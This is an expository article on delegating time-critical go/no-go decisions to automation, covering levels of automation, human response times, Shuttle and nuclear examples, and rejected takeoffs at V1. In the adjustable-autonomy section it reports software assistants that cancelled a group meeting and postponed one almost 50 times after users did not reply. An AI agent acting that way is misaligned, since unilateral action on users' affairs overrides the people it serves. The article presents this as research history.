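# Delegating Go/No-Go Decisions to Automated Systems Under Time Pressure

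## Go/no-go decisions and the ways to divide authority over them

A go/no-go decision is a choice between proceeding with an action and stopping it. It must be made by a deadline, after which the choice is lost or hard to reverse. A rocket countdown contains several such decisions. Some minutes before liftoff, the launch director asks each engineering team whether its part of the vehicle is ready, and each answers "go" or "no go". Even if every team answers "go", the launch can still be stopped. The Space Shuttle's main engines started about six seconds before liftoff, and the onboard computers shut them down if any engine failed to build up thrust properly. The computers did not need an engineer's approval to do this, and there was little time to ask for it.

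A go/no-go decision can go wrong in two ways. A false stop means stopping when proceeding would have been safe, which in a countdown usually causes a delay. A missed stop means proceeding, or stopping too late, when a stop was needed, which can lead to the loss of the vehicle.

In continuous control, such as steering a car, much of the skill lies in making small corrections. A driver who turns the wheel slightly too far turns it back a moment later. A go/no-go decision cannot be corrected this way once the critical point has passed. It also differs from diagnosis. In *Adaptive Automation*, a handbook chapter on how people and machines divide work, Inagaki (2003) follows earlier researchers in separating working out what is going on from choosing what to do about it. A crew that loses an engine early in the takeoff roll can stop the aircraft without knowing why the engine failed. A wrong diagnosis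 can lead to a wrong choice, but a machine may be good at one task and poor at the other, and the choice often has to be made before anyone has an explanation.

### Authority, ability and responsibility

Decision authority is the right to make a choice that takes effect without anyone else's agreement. Ability is having the means, skill and time to act. Responsibility is being answerable for the outcome, whether or not one had the authority to decide. In ordinary life one person usually has all three, so they are easy to confuse.

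A driver can have authority and responsibility without the ability to act, as when a car ahead brakes hard and she has too little time to react. She has full authority over her brakes, and she is responsible because the Convention on Road Traffic of 1968 obliges drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Her car's computer may have detected the danger and be able to brake, yet have no authority to do so. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) doubt that it is wise to blame a person in such a case merely because she formally held all the authority.

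The opposite mismatch arises when a machine has the authority and a person remains answerable. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, discuss electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. These can be hard to control as they move from winged flight to hovering on their rotors, so engineers have proposed an automated hover mode. If the mode engages by itself below a certain ground speed, the pilot no longer decides when to hover but still answers for the result, and has the added task of checking the displays to see what the automation is doing. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) treats consistency between capability, authority, control and responsibility as a design requirement. This requirement is hard to meet when new equipment shifts the ability to a machine while law and custom leave the responsibility with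 a person.

### The ten levels, and the step from approval to veto

A level of automation is a position on a scale that runs from "the human does everything" to "the computer acts and ignores the human". Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater machines, introduced the best-known scale of this kind. Their aim, according to the later textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, was to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. The simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992 has ten levels:

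| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human does everything |
| 2 | Lays out all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts by itself, and always informs the human afterwards |
| 8 | Acts by itself, and informs the human only on request |
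| 9 | Acts by itself, and informs the human only if it selects to do so |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human |

The step that matters most for authority is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 (approval), the machine acts only after a human says yes, while at level 6 (veto), it acts unless a human says no within a set time. An attentive operator with plenty of time might hardly notice the difference, since she can prevent the action at either level, but if she doesn't respond, the machine acts only at level 6. Inagaki therefore places the limit of human final authority at level 5, and holds that anything higher violates the principle of human-centred automation, a school of design in which the human always makes the final decision.

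At level 6, a person with a veto has the final say as long as the veto period is longer than the time she needs to notice the problem, understand it and respond. If the period is shorter, she cannot veto in time, and level 6 works much like level 7.

A system can assign authority over "go" and "no-go" differently. In the Shuttle countdown, proceeding required human agreement, which is roughly level 5, but the automated system could stop the countdown in the last seconds without it, which is level 7 or above. A single level for the whole countdown would hide this difference, so the authority to proceed and the authority to stop need to be assessed separately.

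No single level is best on every measure. Inagaki describes a computer simulation, made with two colleagues, of part of the emergency response to a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear power station. They compared levels 5, 6 and 7 under various assumptions about the reliability of operators and automation. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to complete the sequence, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. The
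 choice between these two levels would therefore depend on whether the designer gives priority to speed or workload.

### Four functions that need not have the same level

Deciding is only one step between a fault and a response. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each. Inagaki's examples from the airliner cockpit show how much these levels vary.

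- Acquiring information includes filtering it. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the sensors may detect it at once, but the system holds back the fire bell until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet, or until some 25 seconds after the takeoff decision speed.
- Analysis turns data into something a person can use. An enhanced ground proximity warning system combines the aircraft's position and flight path with a terrain database, and can colour the terrain on a display red, amber or green according to its height relative to the aircraft.
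- For selecting a decision there is the collision avoidance system known as TCAS, which picks a manoeuvre and tells the pilots to "climb". They should begin within five seconds, but may disregard the advice if they are sure that it is wrong. Inagaki puts this at level 4.
- TCAS has no means of moving the aircraft's controls, so carrying out the decision remains with the pilots.

By withholding the fire bell when stopping has become dangerous, the designers have made part of the go/no-go decision in advance, because a crew cannot decide to stop for a fire it doesn't know about. A high level of automation in acquiring information, the function that seems furthest from authority, can therefore narrow a human's choice even where the human keeps formal authority over it.

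A correct decision can still fail in execution. Near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 responded immediately to a ground proximity warning but did not retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brakes automatically at maximum thrust could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting the brakes extended at maximum thrust. Such a mechanism would leave the decision to climb entirely with the crew.

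A committee of the US National Research Council proposed a similarly mixed arrangement for air traffic control. It favoured a high level of automation for acquiring and analysing information, but wanted human controllers to make the decisions, with automation limited to certain decision aids. Pilots carry out the decisions, leaving much of that work to the autopilot.

Some experimental evidence supports treating the functions separately. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people completed simulation trials at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. Automating execution helped performance most while the automation worked, but the people it had removed from execution recovered less well when it failed. Automating the selection of options lowered workload and improved situation awareness, but raised performance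 only slightly. Having human and machine generate the options jointly was worse than having either do it alone. A study of thirty people at one simulated task cannot settle how a launch team or a flight crew should work, but the results are evidence against assuming that automating different parts of a task has much the same effect.

### Sharing control and trading it

Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished sharing control from trading it. Human and computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade it when they work on the same task at different times (quoted in de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022, *Shared control versus traded control in driving*). A steering system shares control with the driver when it adds a gentle torque while the driver steers. A pilot trades control with the autopilot by flying the takeoff and handing over the aircraft in cruise.

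Researchers disagree about what counts as "sharing." Inagaki includes the case in which a driver steers while the computer manages the speed. De Winter and colleagues define sharing more narrowly, as both parties performing the same task, which either could perform alone under the right conditions. By their definition, the speed control in Inagaki's example is traded and the steering is manual. They also exclude warnings and advice, because the human still has to make the decision and act on it.

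The narrower sense is more useful for go/no-go decisions because it shows a limit of sharing. Two steering forces can combine into a sensible path, but "go" and "stop" cannot be averaged. A crew that brakes for three seconds and then accelerates again has only used up runway. People and machines can gather and analyse the evidence together, but at the moment of choice they need a rule for whose choice takes effect. The rule may give authority to one of them, pass it from one to the other, or allow either to stop the action.

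Automatic emergency braking is an example of authority that passes at the machine's own initiative. Inagaki and Sheridan compare it with a mere warning. Let *d* be the probability that the computer recognises a dangerous situation, *n* the probability that it correctly recognises that the driver is not braking, and *r* the probability that a warned driver responds in time. If the two recognition errors are independent and the brakes work, then for a driver who has failed to react to real danger:

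- a warning prevents the accident with probability *d* × *n* × *r*;
- automatic braking prevents it with probability *d* × *n*.

With illustrative values of 0.95 for *d*, 0.98 for *n* and 0.7 for *r*, the warning succeeds in about 65 per cent of cases and the braking in about 93 per cent. Since *r* cannot exceed 1, the warning can never succeed more often than the braking.

This does not show that the machine should have the authority. If *f* is the probability that the computer mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one, both systems intervene wrongly with probability *f* × *n* when the driver is not braking and has no need to. An unnecessary warning annoys the driver and may lead her to distrust the system, whereas unnecessary braking may get the car hit from behind. The computer can reduce *f* by waiting for more evidence, but delay weakens warnings more than automatic braking because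 it leaves a warned driver less time to respond.

Whether people will accept automatic intervention is a separate problem. In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, people readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked a lane change they wanted to make, even though the computer was set up to make no mistakes. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people tolerate a machine that does what they have failed to do but resist one that prevents what they intend to do. If they are right, crews will resist an automatic stop most when they are determined to continue.

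### Why the Fitts list does not settle the question

An older approach assigns each function to the human or the machine, whichever does it better. The psychologist Paul Fitts published a list for this purpose in 1951. He judged humans better than the machines of the day at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. He considered machines better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once.

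Some of Fitts's list is out of date. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that modern sensors and computers outperform people in several of its categories, and that international meetings have not produced an agreed replacement. A go/no-go decision that must be made in a few seconds calls for judgment, which Fitts assigned to humans, and a quick response, which he assigned to machines. The list has no rule for a task that needs both, and updating its entries would not supply one. The entries also describe what people can do in general, not how good their judgment remains with two seconds left.

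Other critics have objected that the list is too general and has no numbers. Sheridan wrote in 2002 that using it requires context-specific data, which mostly do not exist, though he wanted to keep the underlying idea that people and machines complement each other. Neogi and colleagues add that lists of this kind treat human weaknesses as fixed when many depend on design. They point out that the Fitts report called humans poor *passive* monitors, a narrower claim than the common one that humans are bad at monitoring. They also argue against dismissing human improvisation, citing a set of major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 per cent of these incidents, and in over 45 per cent of those with malfunctions, no checklist or procedure covered the problem.

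Inagaki concludes that designers have to ask who does what *and when*. A person who decides better on average may be tired, overloaded or too late on a given occasion. Changing the allocation during operation addresses this, but then either the human or the computer has to decide when to change it. In 1988 the engineer William Rouse identified a problem with leaving that decision to the human: someone with enough attention to spare for instructing an aid could probably have managed the task without it. The experiments that Inagaki reviews had mixed results. In one, people performed better on part of their work when they chose when to call on the automation. In another, letting the computer choose was more beneficial when workload could change abruptly or unexpectedly. Emergencies are more like the second condition, which is a reason, though hardly a conclusive one, to consider letting the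 computer initiate the change in them.

### What the scales leave out

Some critics complain that the scale of levels gives designers no guidance, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction* replies that the original report never intended any. A more serious problem is that existing models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber on this in a reply to his commentary, and also agree that human information processing alone probably does not determine the outcome. If so, a designer cannot predict from a level how well people will perform at it.

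van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, object that such frameworks assign responsibility but offer little guidance on how people and machines actually form decisions and adapt them over time. They start from a NASA framework of 2003, which already combined an eight-level scale with a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. To this they add a descriptive name for each level, a statement of how closely the human is involved at it, and diagrams of who is responsible for what. Their test case was naval surveillance with uncrewed boats. Two naval experts tried one interface in which the human selects tasks and another in which the automation generates and executes them, in a scenario of rising time pressure, and preferred neither throughout. The researchers then built a mixed version and showed it to two more experts, who also favoured different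 levels at different stages. Four experts are very few, and the main ideas are older than the paper. Parasuraman and colleagues had already allowed a separate level for each function in 2000, and Inagaki traces the idea of changing the allocation during operation to Rouse's work in the 1970s. The paper's own contribution is mainly a common vocabulary in which designers, engineers, commanders and policymakers can discuss such arrangements.

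The mixed design also shows that a label can easily misstate who has authority. In its "human-approved execution" mode for safety-critical actions, the system acts after the operator explicitly approves or after a visible veto countdown runs out. The second condition is level 6 on Sheridan's scale, so the machine may proceed with an action that no human has approved. Whether the operator has any real authority in this mode depends on how long the countdown lasts and how quickly she can veto the action.

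## How much time there is, and how much a human needs

The time budget for a decision runs from the first detectable sign of a problem to the last moment at which a response still works. The time required is the total time for six steps: detecting the sign, diagnosing what it means, deciding what to do, telling whoever has to act, acting, and letting the action take effect. The last step is easy to forget. An order to shut a valve, for example, doesn't stop the flow until the valve has closed.

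The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses similar terms in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), a guide to judging whether operators could bring a reactor to a safe shutdown by hand during a fire. Available time runs from the cue for an action to the harm that follows if nobody acts. Diagnosis time covers examining the data and deciding, and implementation time covers fetching equipment, walking to the right place, doing the job and checking that it worked. An action is feasible if operators can complete it within the available time. It is reliable only if different crews can do so repeatedly, under varying conditions, with a high success rate, so a crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown only that the action is feasible.

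A human can hold authority over a decision only if the time they need is reliably shorter than the time available. The relevant estimate is therefore the probability of finishing in time, not the average reaction time.

An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose the time required follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, so most times cluster together and a few are very long. The median is 3 seconds, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5 for an ordinary operator and 0.25 for a more consistent one.

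| Time budget | Chance of finishing in time, spread 0.5 | Chance of finishing in time, spread 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 36% | 23% |
| 5 seconds | 85% | 98% |
| 10 seconds | 99% | over 99.9% |

The ordinary operator takes about 3.4 seconds on average, but she would finish within that time in only 60 per cent of cases. To finish in 99.9 per cent, she would need 14 seconds, nearly five times the median. Greater consistency helps a lot when the time limit is 5 seconds, but it makes finishing in time less likely when the limit is 2.5 seconds, because most of the consistent operator's times then fall just after the limit. Training that makes people more consistent without making them faster therefore does not help at 2.5 seconds.

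The time budget may be uncertain too. If its median is 5 seconds and it varies independently of the operator's response time, with the same spread of 0.5, the ordinary operator's chance falls from 85 to about 76 per cent. According to a 2014 NRC notice, commenters on draft guidance for manual actions had asked for more help with uncertainty in both the time available and the time needed, and the staff changed the draft in response.

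Drills tend to underestimate how long a task takes. The NRC guide lists what a demonstration may leave out: a locked door, a stiff handwheel, smoke, noise, fire hoses in the way, or an operator who is on the far side of the plant. People also differ in strength, memory and how well they work in breathing apparatus. The guide therefore calls for extra time on top of the demonstrated time.

### Budgets in different fields

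Flight termination is one of the decisions that allow the least time. When a rocket goes off course, a safety officer on the ground may have to destroy it before it endangers people. The trade article *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, from Mobility Engineering, puts the total time for a ground command at three to five seconds. Sending the command takes part of this, leaving 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide. The operator in the invented example would usually be too late, though a trained officer watching for this event may well be faster.

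NASA's *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)*, a set of slides on an onboard unit that makes the decision itself, gives the same figure of three to five seconds, but as the time gained by removing the officer. This gain allows wider boundary limits. At an assumed closing speed of 500 metres per second, a rocket covers 1.5 to 2.5 kilometres in that time, so a range that relies on a human has to set its limit that much further from the area it protects.

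Nuclear regulators require designers to give operators time to act. *Early initiation of safety systems*, from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), advises inspectors that safety systems should keep a facility within safe limits for about 30 minutes without relying on an operator to start, moderate or disable them. That figure is not an estimate of how long operators take to respond. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum intervals that a plant design must provide before designers can count on an operator's action, and according to GlobalSpec's summary, these intervals are not a basis for the actual times in procedures or training. For backing up digital protection systems, the manual action criteria in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) contain no fixed number of minutes. The action must be quick enough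 to deal with the event, and the applicant must validate it as feasible and reliable.

A conditionally automated car drives itself but can ask the driver to take over. The driver's time budget runs from this request, known as the transition demand, until the car can no longer continue safely without her. If she has been reading, she has to understand the traffic before she can decide anything, and takeover experiments measure how long that takes.

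For a spacecraft at Mars, communication alone can use up the time available for a decision. The Eurasia Review analysis *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch* puts the signal delay at roughly 4 to 24 minutes one way, depending on the positions of the planets. A request and its reply can therefore take nearly 50 minutes. If a fault became irreversible after half an hour, controllers on Earth would have about 22 minutes to diagnose it and decide when the planets were close together. When the planets were far apart, the news and the reply could not both arrive in time. Contact isn't guaranteed at shorter distances either. In April 2026, NASA's Orion spacecraft was out of touch with Earth for about 40 minutes while it passed behind the Moon.

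These figures measure different things. The rocket's seconds are a physical limit on the time available, the nuclear half hour is a rule about what a designer may assume, and the Martian delay is part of the time required. Ranking them from shortest to longest would not show where humans can keep authority. An operator with 30 minutes may be too slow if the work takes 40. A rover that can stop safely may lose nothing by waiting an hour for instructions.

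### When to stop gathering information

People who still have time to decide may do better to act at once. More information can improve the choice, but the situation may get worse while they read it. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, modeled this trade-off mathematically for Vista, a system developed in the 1990s to help engineers at NASA's Mission Control monitor the Space Shuttle's propulsion.

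If an engine showed a problem during a critical burn, the flight engineers had to choose between continuing the burn, halting it, and redirecting fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the engine or the whole orbiter. Halting before the Shuttle reached its target velocity could force the crew to ditch in the ocean or make them miss an opportunity to re-enter. An expert estimated how the probability of an explosion grew if the burn continued during a propellant failure.

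Let *A* be an action, *H* a possible state of the engine, *E* the evidence and *t* the time at which someone acts. The expected utility of the action is

EU(*A*, *t*) = Σ *p*(*H* | *E*) × *u*(*A*, *H*, *t*),

where the sum runs over the possible states. The utility *u* depends on the time, so a correct action taken late may be worth less than a cruder one taken now. To find the net value of showing an engineer another piece of data, Horvitz and Barry compare the expected utility of the best choice with the data, after the delay needed to read it, with that of the best choice without it. Data that would not change the choice has no value, and in an emergency it has a cost.

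Suppose an engineer's sensors suggest a propellant failure during a burn, but there is a 70 per cent chance that only a sensor has failed. Halting the burn needlessly means a loss of 20 units, and continuing through a real failure means a loss of 100. The expected loss is 14 units from halting now and 30 from continuing, so the engineer should halt unless more information is available. A further reading that showed for certain whether the failure was real would remove the expected loss of 14 units. But suppose that, if the failure is real, each second of waiting adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing the engine. Waiting then adds 3 units a second to the expected loss (30 per cent × 10 per cent × 100), and the reading is worth waiting for only if it takes less than about 4.7 seconds. If the reading is right only nine times in ten, the limit falls to about 3.6 seconds. If the reading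 is perfect but the failure is 90 per cent likely to be real, the limit is about a fifth of a second.

The second version, Vista-II, went into service at Mission Control in 1993. It interpreted live data from the Shuttle, including signs that a sensor itself had failed, and ranked the possible faults by probability and the available actions by expected utility. It enlarged the display for a subsystem with a problem and kept the others compact. The system only advised, at about level 4 on Sheridan's scale, and the engineers still chose what to do. It was meant to shorten the diagnosis and the decision so that a human could finish both in time.

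There is little evidence that it succeeded. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but they don't report measured gains in speed or accuracy. They acknowledge that the models behind such advice can be incomplete or wrong, and they want later systems to detect when a human probably has the deeper insight. The rule also needs estimates of how quickly things get worse, which somebody has to prepare before the emergency.

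### Asking a human, and taking the decision back

A system that can decide for itself may ask a human and get no answer. If it acts alone, it loses her judgment, but waiting indefinitely may use up all the available time. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) argue in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* that a system should plan a sequence of moves, called a transfer-of-control strategy.

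They came to this idea through failures. Their research group used Electric Elves, a set of software assistants that rescheduled meetings, found speakers and ordered lunch. An early version learned from its users when to ask them for a decision, but then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not replied in time. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

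Their notation is compact. *H* means giving the decision to the human, *A* means that the system decides, and *D* is an action that buys time, such as postponing the meeting. The strategy *H*(5)*A* asks the human, waits five minutes and then lets the system decide. In *HDHA*, the system asks, buys time, asks again and finally decides. Each strategy has an expected value that depends on how good each party's decisions are, how soon the human is likely to answer, what waiting costs, and how much a delay costs and gains. For asking until time *T* and then deciding, it is

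∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) [*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *P*(no answer by *T*) × [*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)].

Here *p*(*t*) describes when the human is likely to answer, *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the expected qualities of the human's and the system's decisions, and *W* is the accumulated penalty for waiting. The system can choose *T* to maximize the total.

Suppose the invented operator from the start of this section is right in 98 per cent of her decisions, and the machine in 90 per cent. With 5 seconds and no backup, she decides correctly and in time in 83 per cent of cases. If the machine decides whenever she hasn't answered by the deadline, the figure rises to 97 per cent, better than either alone. With 2.5 seconds, she answers in time in only about a third of cases, but the combination still reaches 93 per cent. These figures overstate the benefit of the combination, because they assume that waiting until the deadline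 does no harm and that the machine can then act instantly.

Scerri and colleagues show that a system waiting for a human's decision should take the decision back once the expected harm from further delay exceeds the advantage of the human's decision over its own. If the harm from delay grows at a constant rate and the chance of an answer in the next minute never changes, that comparison is the same at every moment, so a system that was right to ask should keep waiting. A time limit helps when the harm accelerates or an answer becomes less likely.

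Postponing a decision to give the human more time to answer helps in fewer cases than one might expect. The extra time is wasted if she is very unlikely to answer, and hardly helps if she is about to answer anyway. For a small meeting with the user in her office, the model gave a value of 14.8 when the assistant decided alone, −277 when it asked and waited indefinitely, and 41.9 when it asked and then decided. Adding a postponement to this last strategy raised the value only to 42.05. When the user was away from the department, a postponement reduced the value from 31.4 to 28.0. For a large meeting with the user away, asking first was no better than deciding alone.

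The deployed assistants used a planning method that chose a strategy for each situation, and the group ran the system for over six months. The serious errors of the earlier version did not recur, although the assistants sometimes asked a few minutes too soon. In a separate test on randomly generated cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70 per cent of cases. These longer strategies were most useful when waiting did a moderate amount of harm. When waiting did little harm, the best strategy was usually to leave the decision with the best decision-maker. When it did a lot of harm, the best strategy was to ask briefly and then act.

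This evidence comes from an office, where the worst outcome was an embarrassing cancellation and the system could postpone almost anything. Its users often took minutes or hours to reply, and the researchers had to estimate the costs. Emergencies pose a problem with the same structure, but the results don't show that the estimates would be good enough there. Using such strategies to govern when current AI agents act, ask or return control is still a proposal, made in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026). The paper notes that repeated requests for approval burden people, and that passing a decision to someone without enough context, time or expertise is ineffective.

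### Lengthening the budget instead

The time-pressure argument for delegation is that the machine should decide because it can finish before the deadline and the human cannot. One reply is that the deadline often results from the design. Designers can give the human more time by detecting the problem earlier, building in holds, or running the operation more slowly. They can also reduce the time the human needs to decide.

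According to an NRC account, the designers of one reactor's emergency cooling system addressed both how much time operators would have and how much they would need. When the tank supplying the cooling water ran low, the plant had to switch its pumps over without interrupting the flow to the core. The designers set the low-level alarm to leave operators a certain amount of time after it sounded. They also automated part of the valve work, though more than ten manual actions remained.

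Another way is to avoid the need for diagnosis during the emergency. The NRC fire guide distinguishes reactive actions, which operators take after working out what has gone wrong, from preventive ones, which they take as soon as they know there is a fire and where it is. A preventive action may turn out to have been unnecessary, but operators don't have to use the available time to find out.

Allowing more time for a decision usually has drawbacks. An earlier warning rests on weaker evidence, so it tends to produce more false stops. In rocketry, giving a safety officer the several seconds they need also means setting tighter limits on how far a rocket can stray. Ranges nevertheless worked this way for years, which suggests that short time budgets alone did not force the change to onboard decisions. NASA also lists lower costs, launches away from established ranges and the ability to handle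 several vehicles at once as advantages. Those may be good reasons for the change, but they concern cost and convenience, and people should weigh them as such.

Delegation can itself give a human more time to decide. Under the ONR guidance, automatic systems hold the plant within its limits for the first half hour or so, and operators can use that time to understand the event and choose what to do next. The machine has authority over the early protective action but not over everything that follows. This seems the most attractive arrangement where it is available, but it requires a machine that can make it safe to wait.

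Some operations have no safe state to wait in at the critical moment. A rover that has lost its bearings can stop driving, at worst missing something worth observing, but a capsule re-entering the atmosphere cannot pause its descent. Eurasia Review points out that better relay satellites would reduce some interruptions in contact but could not shorten the light-travel time to Mars. A pilot who loses an engine near the takeoff decision speed has a second or two before too little runway remains to stop. In such cases the system cannot wait for a human, and the case for delegation is strong if the machine can make the decision well enough. A lack of time shows only that the human will be too late, and a machine that answers on time may do no better if its data is bad.

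## Engine failure during takeoff: a model of who should decide

If an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway, the crew must either stop on the remaining runway or take off on the working engines. Every second they spend deciding uses up runway. Crews therefore make most of the decision before the aircraft moves, by calculating a speed called V1 for each takeoff. The rule is to stop if an engine fails before the aircraft reaches V1 and to continue if it fails after.

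V1 is the highest speed at which a pilot can take the first stopping action, such as closing the thrust levers, and still stop in the distance available. It is also the lowest speed at which an aircraft that has just lost an engine can continue and reach the required height within the takeoff distance. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the weather and the runway. Many manuals call it the "takeoff decision speed", a definition that *500 Meters to Spare* (Lacagnina, 2011) describes as erroneous. The pilot must decide to stop before V1, because the first stopping action is due by that speed. Certification rules assume that the crew needs one second before V1 to recognise the failure, according to *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010), a study for the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR.

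### What the pilot has to do

Inagaki estimates that the pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it warrants stopping, and pull back the throttles. An airliner typically gains 3 to 6 knots a second, so if the crew takes three seconds, the aircraft will be going 9 to 18 knots faster when they act.

A three-second delay is not unusual. Van Es describes a 1970 Qantas simulator study in which an engine failed without warning just before V1. Someone called out the failure within two seconds in 86 per cent of cases. After the call, the pilot reacted within two seconds in only 65 per cent, and took more than four seconds in 17 per cent. In a later simulator study by Harris and Khan, experienced airline pilots responded faster to a call to stop as the aircraft's speed rose, but more slowly again as they approached V1. Pilots may therefore hesitate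 most when they have the least time to decide. In five real accidents, pilots took between 0.8 and 4 seconds to act after recognising the problem.

Pilots also get little practice outside the simulator. They reject about one takeoff in 1,800, and almost 90 per cent of those rejections happen below 100 knots, so only about one takeoff in 18,000 is rejected at a higher speed. A long-haul pilot can expect to reject a takeoff, at any speed, about once in 25 years.

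Airlines have tried to simplify the decision. Most divide the takeoff at a speed between 70 and 100 knots. Below that speed, the crew stops for any fault they notice, and between that speed and V1 they stop only for an engine failure or something that affects safe handling. Many airlines also let only the captain call and carry out a rejected takeoff. Boeing recommended this after a simulator study in which the stopping margins were smallest when the first officer did both. That study had only six such trials, with an experienced captain playing the first officer, but Boeing became more confident after testing a large group of airline crews.

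### What the accident record shows

In 1993, after several accidents, Boeing and other companies released the Takeoff Safety Training Aid, which explained the V1 rule and recommended better procedures. To find out whether it had worked, Van Es collected 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008 in which the crew of a commercial jet or turboprop began to stop after V1. In 90 per cent of them, the aircraft could not stop on the runway.

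| | 1980–1993 | 1994–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and serious incidents per 10 million takeoffs | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Reasons unrelated to the engines | 77% | 82% |
| Decision to stop judged wrong | 51% | 44% |
| Decision to stop judged right | 33% | 32% |
| Impossible to judge | 16% | 24% |

The rate fell by about a quarter, but van Es found no clear proof that the training aid was the cause. Engines and tyres had become more reliable, maintenance may have improved, and newer aircraft suppressed minor warnings during takeoff. The quality of the decisions hardly changed. The share of wrong decisions fell from 51 to 44 per cent, but mostly because more cases in the second period were unclear. Excluding unclear cases, it fell only from about 60 to 58 per cent.

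These percentages do not measure how often pilots choose wrongly, because the sample contains only events that ended badly or nearly did. It leaves out crews who correctly continued and crews who stopped after V1 without serious consequences. Van Es also judged the decisions with hindsight, and stresses that most of the pilots believed at the time that they were right. The sample does show that mistaken stops contribute to a large share of these accidents. Lacagnina cites a Flight Safety Foundation study of 113 accidents in which aircraft left the runway during takeoff, and in 45 per cent of them crews had rejected the takeoff above V1.

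Engine trouble accounted for 18 per cent of the reasons for stopping in the later period, but 31 per cent of the reasons for stops that van Es judged wrong. This is partly because the rule makes stopping after V1 for a single engine failure almost always wrong, whereas a crew that cannot lift the nose may have no choice but to stop. A machine could therefore apply the rule most easily to engine failure, even though it is not the most common problem.

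### Inagaki's argument

Inagaki developed a mathematical model of this decision between 1997 and 2000. Scerbo and Mouloua (1998), in *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, published a short account by Inagaki himself, and he added detail in later papers. The model starts when a sensor reports an engine failure during the takeoff roll, and rests on five assumptions:

1. The alert can be false.
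2. The pilot can misjudge it, taking a true alert for a false one or the reverse. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms much like those of an engine failure.
3. The pilot may hesitate, unable to say whether the alert is true. She then either trusts it and treats the engine as failed, or distrusts it and treats the engine as working.
4. She needs time to recognise the alert, decide and act.
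5. A wrong or late decision has a cost that depends on the situation.

In *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, Inagaki (2005) distinguishes three bad outcomes. The crew may stop unnecessarily. They may take off when they should have stopped, and then have to dump fuel and make an emergency landing. Or they may begin to stop after V1 and run off the end of the runway. Here, the first is called a false stop and the other two missed stops, although a crew that overruns after V1 may also have had no good reason to stop.

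Inagaki compares the expected loss, given an alert, for three decision-makers: the automated system (*L*ₐ), a pilot who trusts the alert when she hesitates (*L*ₜ), and a pilot who distrusts it when she hesitates (*L*_d). The result depends on when the alert comes.

| When the alert comes | Order of expected losses | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | *L*_d ≤ *L*ₜ ≤ *L*ₐ | The pilot |
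| Near V1, but a pilot who does not hesitate can begin to stop in time | *L*_d ≤ *L*ₜ; *L*ₐ may be higher or lower | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, when only the computer can begin to stop in time | *L*_d ≤ *L*ₜ; *L*ₐ may be higher or lower | Depends on the situation |
| So close to V1 that neither can begin to stop in time | *L*ₐ ≤ *L*_d ≤ *L*ₜ | The computer |

Far below V1, a pilot has time to recognise a false alert and can still stop on the runway even if she responds slowly. A computer that acts on every alert also stops for the false ones. If the engine fails so close to V1 that the aircraft can no longer stop on the runway, the right choice is to continue. The computer continues, but the pilot may not realise that it is too late to stop, because the engine failed before V1. Between these two cases, whether the pilot or the computer decides better depends on how often alerts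 are false, how often the pilot hesitates and how much harm each error does.

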